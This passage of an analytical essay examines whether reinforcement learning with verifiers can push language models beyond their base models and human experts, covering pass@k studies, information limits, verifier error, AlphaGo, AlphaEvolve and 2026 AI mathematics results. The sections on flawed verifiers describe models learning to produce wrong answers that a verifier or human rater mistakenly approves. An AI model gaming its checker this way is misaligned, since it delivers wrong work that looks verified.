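Longer training cannot be the whole explanation. Coverage fell as Yue and colleagues' GRPO runs continued, and Wu and colleagues saw the same with another algorithm, DAPO. Over 300 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88% to 80%. On two harder benchmarks, it rose at some intermediate points but ended lower than it started. More training seems to help only if something prevents the model from losing its rarer solutions.

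Outside information matters more consistently. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same dataset in two ways, by imitating worked solutions, which show the steps to an answer, and by DAPO, where the reward only indicates whether the answer is correct. On the Minerva benchmark, DAPO scored 41% on the first attempt and imitation 36%. At 256 attempts, imitation reached 67%, the base model 63% and DAPO 55%. In Yang's long runs, the model trained on worked solutions also stayed ahead of the base model up to 4,096 attempts.

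The room for improvement also differs. If a base model already solves nearly every problem in a benchmark within a few thousand attempts, training can add very few solved problems but can lose many. Wu and colleagues' weakest model, with one billion parameters, gained 83 maths problems and lost 104 at 256 attempts, a much more even balance than ProRL's 9 gained and 62 lost. Pass@k tests on mathematics are somewhat biased toward finding sharpening because pretraining and distillation have covered the subject so thoroughly.

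### Do the findings carry over to frontier systems?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the few comparisons across sizes give reason for caution about applying it to larger models. Losses were heaviest at 1.5 billion parameters. Yang found no losses that the data supported at 7 billion, and Wu and colleagues found only small ones at 14 billion. These models also differ in training recipe, so scale may not be the cause.

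*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest open experiment, which applied RLVR directly to pretrained models with 104 billion and one trillion parameters. The paper reports an early "discovery" phase, when the range of problems the model can solve expands, and then a long "sharpening" phase, when it becomes more reliable within that range. After the first stage of training, the larger model scored 84% on AIME 2026 and the smaller one 65%. The two phases would explain why studies that look at different points in training disagree. But the paper describes discovery as unlocking "dormant pathways", which sounds more like finding rare solutions than creating new ones.

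Outsiders cannot run the test on the leading commercial systems because it requires the base models, which companies do not release. Companies also do not disclose which objective they use, how long they train, or how much of the data consists of another model's solutions, and the open experiments found that all of these can affect the outcome. Even with the base models, the usual benchmarks would be little help. Tang and colleagues list several commercial models that score above 95% on AIME 2026, which leaves almost no problems on which either the base or the trained model could improve.

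The results from Yue and colleagues therefore don't prove that frontier systems can do only what their base models could, nor do the gains in *KARL* or MaxRL prove that these systems have gone beyond people. Every benchmark here consists of questions whose answers someone already knew or could check, so a model can far outperform its base on them without outdoing the people who wrote them. A company could test premise 2 on its own system by taking hard problems that the trained model solves, sampling the base model many thousands of times on each, and checking how reliably the base performs the individual steps.

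## What information does a verifier add?

Without outside feedback, self-training cannot increase a model's information about the correct answers. This limit, the data-processing inequality, assumes that developers make the trained model M′ from the base model M alone. When they also use a verifier's verdicts, V, the bound becomes

I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; M) + I(W; V | M),

where W again stands for the correct answers. The extra term is the information that the verdicts carry beyond what the base model already holds. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so N checks raise the limit by at most N bits.

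Suppose a model has read everything ever written about two new compounds and still gives each an even chance of dissolving faster. Sharpening can only turn this into a confident guess. One laboratory test settles the question, and training on the result gives the model a bit of information that was in no text. (The bound is only a maximum. Running the same test again adds almost nothing, and training may store the result badly.)

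### How a rare answer becomes the usual one

An idealised calculation shows what a right-or-wrong reward could do. As in the earlier calculation, training with a penalty β for drifting from the base model ideally multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. In strict sharpening, r was the model's own log-probability. Now r is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Before rescaling, every accepted answer therefore gains the same factor, exp(1/β), and every rejected answer keeps its old probability. If s is the base model's total probability of giving an acceptable answer, the new total is

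s′ = s · exp(1/β) / ( s · exp(1/β) + 1 − s ).

As β shrinks toward zero, s′ approaches 1. The accepted answers keep their proportions relative to each other, so the limit is

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) / s for accepted answers, and 0 for the rest.

This is the base model's distribution conditioned on the answer being correct, assuming the verifier makes no mistakes. A program that sampled the base model repeatedly and printed only the first answer to pass the verifier would produce the same distribution.

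If one in a million of the model's answers is acceptable, a β of about 0.072 raises the acceptable share to one half, and a β of about 0.054 raises it to 99%. Strict sharpening can't do this because it never changes which of two answers is more probable. In the earlier example, where a common error was slightly more probable than the correct answer, sharpening drives the correct answer's probability toward zero, while conditioning raises it to 100%.

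The formula contains no term for human ability. Suppose one in a million of the base model's answers to an open problem is better than anything a person has produced, and the verifier accepts only that answer. The ideal trained model then gives that answer every time. Training has only moved probability among answers in the exact support, as premise 2 requires, but the trained model's answer is still superhuman.

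The calculation assumes that training finds the rare answer, which may take a million attempts. It also treats each prompt separately, as if the verifier had checked answers to all of them. On new, unchecked prompts, the result depends on how well the network generalises from the prompts it trained on.

The penalty matters even when tiny. Without it, a model that always gives the same accepted answer scores as well as one that keeps the base model's full variety of accepted answers, and Mittal and colleagues warn that training can collapse to a single answer. With a vanishingly small penalty, the optimum is the perfect-scoring distribution closest to the base model.

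### Correctness against the model's own score

Mittal and colleagues' comparison of self-reward with a correctness reward exaggerates the benefit of the outside check, because the bias toward short answers caused much of the small model's collapse. When they removed that bias by computing the score over a fixed number of tokens, the same model reached 60.0% on MATH500, compared with 65.8% with the correctness reward. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figures were 44.5% and 50.6%. The outside check therefore still added about six points for each model.

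Checking answers for correctness helped more on harder problems, at least when answer length could vary. Qwen3-4B-Instruct started at 29.5% on AIME 2024. Training on likelihood raised its score to a peak of 35.4%, but the score fell to 12.0% by the end, while training on correctness finished at 40.9%. The correctness-trained model also solved 67% of the 30 problems within 16 attempts, compared with 46% for the base model. The likelihood-trained model's reward kept rising even as its accuracy fell, so the decline came from the choice of reward rather than a failure to optimise it.

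In another test, Mittal and colleagues combined the two signals, aiming for

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^α · exp(r/β).

With α = 4, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed to about 19% on MATH500 when β was 0.01 but finished at 65.6% when β was 0.0001. The verifier's signal probably had to be so strong because whole texts have extremely small probabilities. A β of 0.01 multiplies the weight of correct answers by e^100, which adds 100 to their log-weight. But if a correct derivation has a log-probability of −60 and a wrong one-line answer has −5, the fourth power turns the gap of 55 into 220, which outweighs the added 100.

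A verifier can improve a model's accuracy just by choosing among answers the model already produces. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which are numbers that ordinary software computes easily. For each matrix, they kept 50 high-probability candidate answers. The candidate that the model rated most probable was within 1% of the truth for 19.2% of matrices, but at least one of the 50 was that close for 60.4%. A verifier that picked the closest candidate would therefore more than triple the model's accuracy. The model's own choice was slightly better (20.2%) when it took the most probable token at each step than when it chose among the 50 candidates.

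### How much one check tells

The information in a verdict depends on how surprising it is. If an attempt passes with probability s, a success carries log₂(1/s) bits and a failure log₂(1/(1 − s)) bits. At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, a success carries about 10 bits and a failure only 0.0014. Averaged over both outcomes, a check yields

H(s) = s · log₂(1/s) + (1 − s) · log₂(1/(1 − s)),

which comes to about 0.011 bits.

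| Chance that one attempt passes | Bits in a success | Average bits per check | Batches of 16 with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 0.00002 | 0.002% |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | over 99.99% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 15% |

The average information from a check peaks at one bit, when half the attempts pass. Checks add little on problems the model almost always solves, and equally little on problems it almost never solves. These figures are slightly too high because they assume that nothing in an answer's text hints at whether it is right. If a model's wrong answers tend to look hesitant, the verdict adds less information.

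The number of bits in a success also measures how far the ideal update moves the model on that question. If the base model succeeds with probability s, the KL divergence between the model conditioned on success and the base model is exactly log(1/s), which is about 10 bits when s is 1 in 1,000.

Byrnes estimates that RLVR might supply only about 0.01% of the information a model gets from training. This may well be right, but it doesn't imply a ceiling on the model's ability, because a few bits can turn a practically unreachable answer into the usual one. Picking out one answer in a million takes only about 20 bits, roughly the information in four words of ordinary English by Claude Shannon's classic estimate of about one bit per letter. Those bits are a negligible share of the information from training, but collecting them takes a million checks on average.

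### When every attempt fails

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show why GRPO learns nothing from a batch in which every attempt fails. The algorithm samples a group of G answers to one question and gives answer i the weight

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group),

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A positive weight makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If all 16 answers fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero. The same happens if all 16 succeed. If one succeeds and 15 fail, the success gets a weight of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26.

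The last column of the table gives the share of batches in which the reward has any effect. The penalty for drifting from the base model still applies in the others. At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, a batch of failures contains about 0.02 bits of information. It only rules out 16 wrong answers and doesn't indicate how to find a right one, so even a better algorithm could not learn much from it.

For small s, the share of useful batches is about G · s, so it grows in proportion to the pass rate. Each round of training can therefore give the next round more useful batches. If one round raises a pass rate from 0.1% to 1% and the next raises it to 10%, the share of useful batches goes from 1.6% to 15% to 81%. Easier problems can start this process when they exercise the same skills as the hard ones, because they regularly produce mixed batches from the beginning.

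*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of a reward depends heavily on how often the model already gives the rewarded answer. The researchers rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of its answers before training, made little progress for about 40 steps, and then reached 99.9%. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and reached only 10%. Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation in 10,000 tries, learned nothing. When the researchers first used imitation to raise Qwen3-8B's rate to 43%, the same reward took it to 100%.

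### Partial credit and a few worked solutions

Partial credit replaces one rare success with several common ones. In the earlier 20-step problem, a complete solution provides 20 bits, but the model almost never produces one. Checking each step provides the same 20 bits, one for each correct step, and correct steps come quickly.

Clay and colleagues tested partial credit on a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Another language model graded each attempt on how many of five milestones toward the solution it reached, and the reward rose steeply with each milestone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with a right-or-wrong reward, and 92.2% after training with partial credit.

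Clay and colleagues take this as evidence that the limits other researchers found in RLVR come from sparse rewards and not from reinforcement learning itself, but the experiment is too narrow to establish that. The base model already solved the problem about once in 26 attempts, so training didn't make a new problem solvable at the sampling budgets Yue and colleagues used. The scarcity of successes also can't fully explain why the right-or-wrong reward failed, because at a success rate of 3.9%, almost half of all batches of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. In a version of the model that the researchers first trained to avoid the correct answer, partial credit restored many of the intermediate steps, but the success rate stayed at zero.

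The milestones also came from the known solution. They identified which intermediate results were worth reaching, which is much more information than whether the answer was right. Nobody could write such a list for an unsolved problem. Some partial signals are still available for open problems, such as the number of tests a program passes or the measured strength of a material, though they can be misleading. In the quotation task, rewarding closeness to the target raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 0.5% to nearly 50%. But a copy that had already learned the quotation did worse with this reward than with one for exact matches, probably because near misses also earned reward.

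Cai and colleagues used worked solutions instead. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they sampled up to 256 answers to every training problem to find the ones the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the limit of what the model could solve. They trained the model to imitate these solutions, then used GRPO to train it on problems of suitable difficulty. Each model saw only 60 to 103 teacher solutions in total.

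Averaged over five models and three maths benchmarks, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Individual results for ordinary RLVR ranged from a gain of 24 points for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 to a loss of 18 for a Llama model on MATH500. Two of the three benchmarks have 30 problems each, so a ten-point change on either means three problems.

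The teacher's solutions also contribute to the gain, since a full written solution carries far more information than a verifier's yes or no. Cai and colleagues did not test these solutions without the reinforcement learning that followed, so the size of their contribution is unknown. The value of repeating the rounds is also uncertain. Qwen3-8B initially failed 88 of its 1,948 training problems in all 256 attempts, then 71, 58 and 48 after successive rounds. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number dropped from 113 to 41 in the first round and then rose slightly to 45. The method suits problems that a stronger system can already solve, because no teacher exists for problems that no one can solve yet.

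### New facts and new computation

No amount of thinking could have settled the result of the laboratory test on the two compounds. By contrast, a proof checker's rules fit in a short program, and those rules together with the proof fully determine its verdict. The rules of chess likewise determine the best moves in every position, even though nobody can work them all out. If the base model already contains the rules, such a verifier adds nothing to the right-hand side of the inequality at the start of this section, because a reasoner with unlimited time could predict every verdict.

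The same fact makes the inequality harmless in these domains. A model that contains the rules of chess already has, in Shannon's sense, all the information needed for perfect play, but it lacks the computation to extract that information. As with the re-sorted phone book, training stores the results of a long search so that the model can use them quickly, and the verifier picks out the results worth storing.

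A verdict that follows from the rules can still be unpredictable to a learner with limited computing power. Encryption relies on this. A short program can stretch a 256-bit key into billions of digits that no practical test can distinguish from random ones. By Shannon's measure, someone who has the program but not the key lacks only 256 bits, yet they have no practical way to predict the next digit better than by guessing. For this reason, cryptographers define versions of entropy that depend on the observer's computing power. The 10 bits in a rare successful proof are information of this kind, new to the model but not a new fact about the world. Foster and colleagues' theorem likewise separates the outside information a learner needs from the computation it needs.

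Most verifiers used in training fall somewhere between a laboratory and a proof checker.

| Verifier | What a verdict brings | What it may wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | A fact about the world | A fluke, or the result of a badly designed test |
| Human rater | A fact about human judgement, and indirectly about the subject | A persuasive error |
| Answer key | A result that someone already worked out | The right answer from faulty reasoning |
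| Unit tests | Computation, guided by a programmer's choice of tests | A program that fails on untested inputs |
| Proof checker | Computation | A valid proof of a badly stated theorem |

The kind of verifier affects how far a model can exceed human level. With a proof checker, a system could in principle go far beyond existing mathematics using only rules that people wrote down long ago, and more computing power would speed it up. In chemistry or medicine, it would also need new experimental results, so its progress would be limited by how fast someone could run the experiments. An answer key covers only questions that people have already answered, so a model trained with one can exceed the key's authors only by applying what it learned to other questions, or by being faster and more reliable.

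### When the verifier is wrong

The ideal update conditions on acceptance, which is the same as correctness only if the verifier never errs. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

s / ( s + (1 − s) · f ).

If half of a model's answers are correct and the verifier accepts 1% of the wrong ones, about 99% of accepted answers are correct. If only 1 in 1,000 of the model's answers is correct, the same verifier produces a pool of accepted answers that is only 9% correct. When the correct answer appears once in a million attempts, 99.9% of accepted answers are wrong even if the verifier accepts only 1 in 1,000 wrong answers. Training on them would make the model usually produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. To pick out rarer correct answers, the verifier's error rate has to fall about as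 fast as those answers become rare. This is a serious obstacle to superhuman answers in fields where checking depends on judgement.

Feng and colleagues prove a related result for models that train on filtered synthetic data. They consider questions with two possible answers. A generator gets a share p of the labels wrong, and the verifier keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if (1 − p) · φ is greater than p · ψ, which means that p must be below

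p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

When a verifier filters a generator's labels, a simple linear classifier can train on the ones it keeps. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if p, the fraction of the generator's labels that are wrong, is below a breakdown point p*, and it gets every answer wrong if p is above p*. Without a verifier, p* is 0.5. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones raises p* to 0.9, so training succeeds even if almost 90% of the original labels were wrong. A mediocre verifier can therefore make a poor generator's labels usable, as long as the fraction of wrong labels stays below p*.

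Real training doesn't switch so suddenly, but the verifier's quality had a similar effect on the matrix task. Feng and colleagues trained new models on up to ten million of the first model's predictions. Without filtering, the new model was worse than the first. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the first once the verifier was at least about twice as likely to keep a correct prediction as a wrong one. That is a fairly low bar, perhaps because wrong eigenvalues rarely agree with each other, unlike wrong answers to a yes-or-no question.

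A more capable model is not always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues filtered news summaries written by Llama-2. Filtering with a Llama-3 model, which wrote better summaries itself, worked about as well as filtering at random. Filtering by Llama-2's own scores worked better and produced a model that outperformed the original. Llama-2 was selecting among articles as well as summaries, and they think the gain came from the change in the mix of articles.

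### Where repeated rounds end up

One round of filtering can help even if the verifier is somewhat biased. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when developers generate, filter and retrain many times. It uses linear regression, in which a model estimates a set of coefficients θ* from noisy data. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients, θ_c, which the paper calls the verifier's "knowledge center". θ_c is never shared, and the verifier only accepts data points close enough to what θ_c predicts.

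In suitable set-ups, the expected squared distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's θ_c provably shrinks by a constant factor in each round, apart from a noise term that vanishes as the number of samples grows. The estimate therefore converges to θ_c, and it reaches the truth only if θ_c is the true value. A stricter verifier speeds up the convergence but does not change the value the estimate converges to.

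Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 2.0, the verifier's value is 2.3, and the model's first estimate is 1.2. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's value, the estimates are 1.2, 1.75, 2.03, 2.16, 2.23 and so on. The model's error falls from 0.8 to 0.03 in two rounds, then rises toward 0.3. A developer who looked only at the first two rounds would expect the improvement to continue.

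The proof covers only linear regression. Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on a program that draws handwritten digits, which they first trained on 500 real images. In each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 images kept the best 10% of the program's drawings. After 40 rounds, the program scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A program trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.6. The program with the verifier improved quickly at first and then levelled off. With weaker verifiers, it levelled off early or began to get worse. Through thousands of accept-or-reject decisions, the verifier had passed on much of what it had learned from the 60,000 images.

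A human verifier does not necessarily hold a system to human level, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. A chemist who would never have thought of a synthesis route may be able to confirm that each reaction in it works. Training on that chemist's judgement can take a system up to the best answers the chemist can recognise. Past that point, the system learns to produce whatever the chemist mistakenly approves.

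With a proof checker, the limit is usually the model's ability to find a proof instead. The checker almost never misjudges whether a proof is valid, so a model can train against it for many rounds without learning to satisfy the wrong standard. But if the base model's chance of producing a complete proof is 10^(−60) and no easier problem or intermediate result leads toward one, the checker will reject every attempt in any feasible search.

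## Have systems guided by verifiers outperformed the best people?

Training with a good enough verifier can in principle make a superhuman answer the model's usual one. The board game Go offers the cleanest comparison between systems in practice and the best people, because researchers built one program from human games and a closely related one from the rules alone.

### Go with and without human games

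In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo in stages. First, a network learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions. It then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning, until it beat the network trained only on human moves in more than 80% of games. A second network learned from self-play to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations before each move, using the networks to decide which ones to explore.

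Inside that search, the network trained to imitate human players worked better than the one trained to win. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Some RLVR models lose rare solutions in a similar way.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in 2016. In the second game against Lee, its search picked the now-famous move 37, which its model of human play gave a probability of about one in 10,000.

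AlphaGo Zero started from random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) explain its training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. For each position, a network gives every move a a probability P(a) and estimates who will win. The program then runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play by repeatedly choosing the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a)).

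Here N(a) is the number of earlier visits to move a, Q(a) is the average estimated result of those visits, ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high P(a) but shrinks as visits to them accumulate, so the results gradually outweigh the network's initial estimate. Random noise in the starting probabilities gives every legal move a chance of a visit.

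The share of visits each move received then becomes the network's new training target. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the search visits them 320, 1,200 and 80 times. The targets are then 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The search can put the second move first, which strict sharpening could never do, because the search examines where each move leads. It relies on estimates that are repeatedly corrected by training on who won finished games. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

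After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The table includes a larger Zero network that trained for 40 days.

| Version | Learned first from | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 60–0 against leading professionals online | 4,858 |
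| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Self-play | | 3,055 |

Master matters more than Zero for the ceiling argument because it started from human games, so premise 1 applied to it. It still became far stronger than the best professionals. Zero shows that the human games were not necessary.

The last row shows that, without search, the fully trained network rated slightly below the version that beat Fan Hui. Through self-training, the network had learned much of what earlier searches found, but the superhuman player was the network combined with a new search at every move.

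### What makes Go a favourable case

A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, so a search can try even moves that people would almost never play. When a language model writes a long proof, there are exponentially many possible continuations. The rules of Go also let a computer play millions of complete games and determine the winner of each.

Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent improves along with the player. The program therefore keeps winning about half its games, the rate at which each result is most informative. A very hard maths problem does not adjust to the model's ability.

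Even superhuman Go programs have weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit KataGo, an open-source relative of AlphaGo Zero. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was otherwise a weak player, and human experts could learn its strategy. KataGo's training had given it little practice with the positions in which it lost.

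### Selection without retraining

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) surpassed human results without any change to the weights of the Gemini models that proposed new programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. The system picks some earlier programs from a database, shows them to a Gemini model along with their scores, and asks for an edit. It then runs and scores the edited program, and keeps a varied collection of the better programs for later prompts.

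One problem AlphaEvolve worked on was multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs seven for 2 × 2 matrices, so applying it twice solves the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that needs 48, the first improvement in 56 years among methods that also work recursively on larger complex matrices. Anyone can check that the procedure is correct by multiplying out its formulas.

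The Gemini models found the 48-step procedure indirectly, by editing a numerical optimisation program that then searched for it. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the evolutionary loop, so that the models always worked from the original program. A fixed model can therefore find better solutions when its prompts include earlier successes than when it keeps sampling from the same prompt.

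### Open problems on a fixed budget

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, called OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses this remark in comparing mathematics with chess and Go. Unlike those games, mathematics has no opposing player. On an open problem, a system is compared with everyone who has tried to solve it, and there is rarely any record of how many people tried or how hard they worked.

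Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, partly addressed this difficulty by having an expert, Thomas Bloom, choose the problems. Bloom keeps a catalogue of the questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 652 of which were unsolved in August 2026. He picked 68 that he considered significant and difficult. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with limits of $300 of computation and 72 hours.

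A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and it solved three more.

| Erdős problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
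| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so none would have fit within the official budget. All 172 attempts at the other 63 problems failed. Most of those problems had only two to five attempts each, too few to rule out a good chance of success on any one of them, but together the failures mean that success was uncommon across the set.

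Requiring proofs in Lean probably makes the scores too low. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős question, the unit distance conjecture, its written proof took 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

The numbers are small, but the two official successes are unusually clean evidence. Bloom chose only problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Nobody had solved them, the agent worked without human help during the attempt, and a program checked the answer. By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

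### From hundreds of manuscripts to the Riemann hypothesis

That release came on 6 October and contained 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an unreleased model and says each took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed.

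At the time of the release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and the others relied on people to check them. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Even with a Lean proof, someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

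The most important of the October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, by showing that none has a real part above 7/8. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8), compared with roughly x^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. For x = 10^16, these bounds are about 10^14 and 10^8. The proof has a complete Lean version, which others have replicated.

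Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with an internal version of Claude. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge's colleagues soon cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes successful checks by Michael Rubinstein at Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland at MIT.

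### Are the ideas new?

A correct solution to an open problem is new text, because no human had published it. It may still combine familiar methods in a new way.

The quasi-Riemann proof, the one that experts have studied most closely, seems to combine existing ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it relies on hidden connections between old concepts, though mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques it draws on, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that people had toyed with many of its parts but perhaps "hadn't had the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together".

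Experts have not yet settled how original the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Keating's first impression is that it uses "completely different ingredients" from the October proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to say how much is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the proof, says mathematicians know it is correct but do not know what it is.

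Rubinstein has since broken the main argument into 15 steps, which Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises. The argument links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, both long-established subjects. One central idea is to construct objects that must be both highly divisible and small. These requirements conflict, since no positive whole number below 1,000 is divisible by 1,000. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that no new kind of mathematics has been found in it so far. That could change as people read more of the proof.

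It is also unclear how much a new connection differs from a new concept. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao as saying in March that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected. By that standard, a system that only combines existing ideas could still produce what mathematicians had hoped a great discovery would bring.

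### What deserves the credit?

These results do not show what self-training contributes by itself. OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the company trained its model. According to Leech and colleagues, only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. The quasi-Riemann result did not follow the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computation than the three-hour average.

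Epoch AI has disclosed much more about how its agent works. The agent can run code, call a computer algebra system, delegate to copies of itself, consult 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023, and keep trying until Lean accepts a proof. Any success therefore combines human literature, a trained model and a long search with a verifier. AlphaEvolve shows that such a search can beat human records without further training of the model. Separating these contributions would require running the same agent on Astra's unreleased base model.

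Alpöge and Claude both contributed to his proof. By his account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in the parts it supplied. Together they outdid everyone who had tried before, but their work is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's runs of what a system can do without a mathematician choosing the direction.

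### Which ceilings fall

In Go, a system has surpassed both the best individual player and the human tradition as a whole. Master learned from human games and then beat professionals who had inherited centuries of theory. No actual group of people has come close to searching as well as a computer, though a large enough group with unlimited time could in principle do so.

In mathematical proof and algorithm design, systems guided by verifiers have outperformed the best individual on particular problems. AlphaEvolve and Astra found answers that no one had published and that computers could check. They did so on a minority of the problems they tried, so the evidence does not support the broader claim that these systems are better than leading specialists at mathematics in general.

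In mathematics, the evidence is still consistent with a ceiling at what a large group of people could do given enough time. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis, and five outside physicists accepted it in November. The proof extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. There may also be a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI assistance and began sharing months before Alpöge's announcement.

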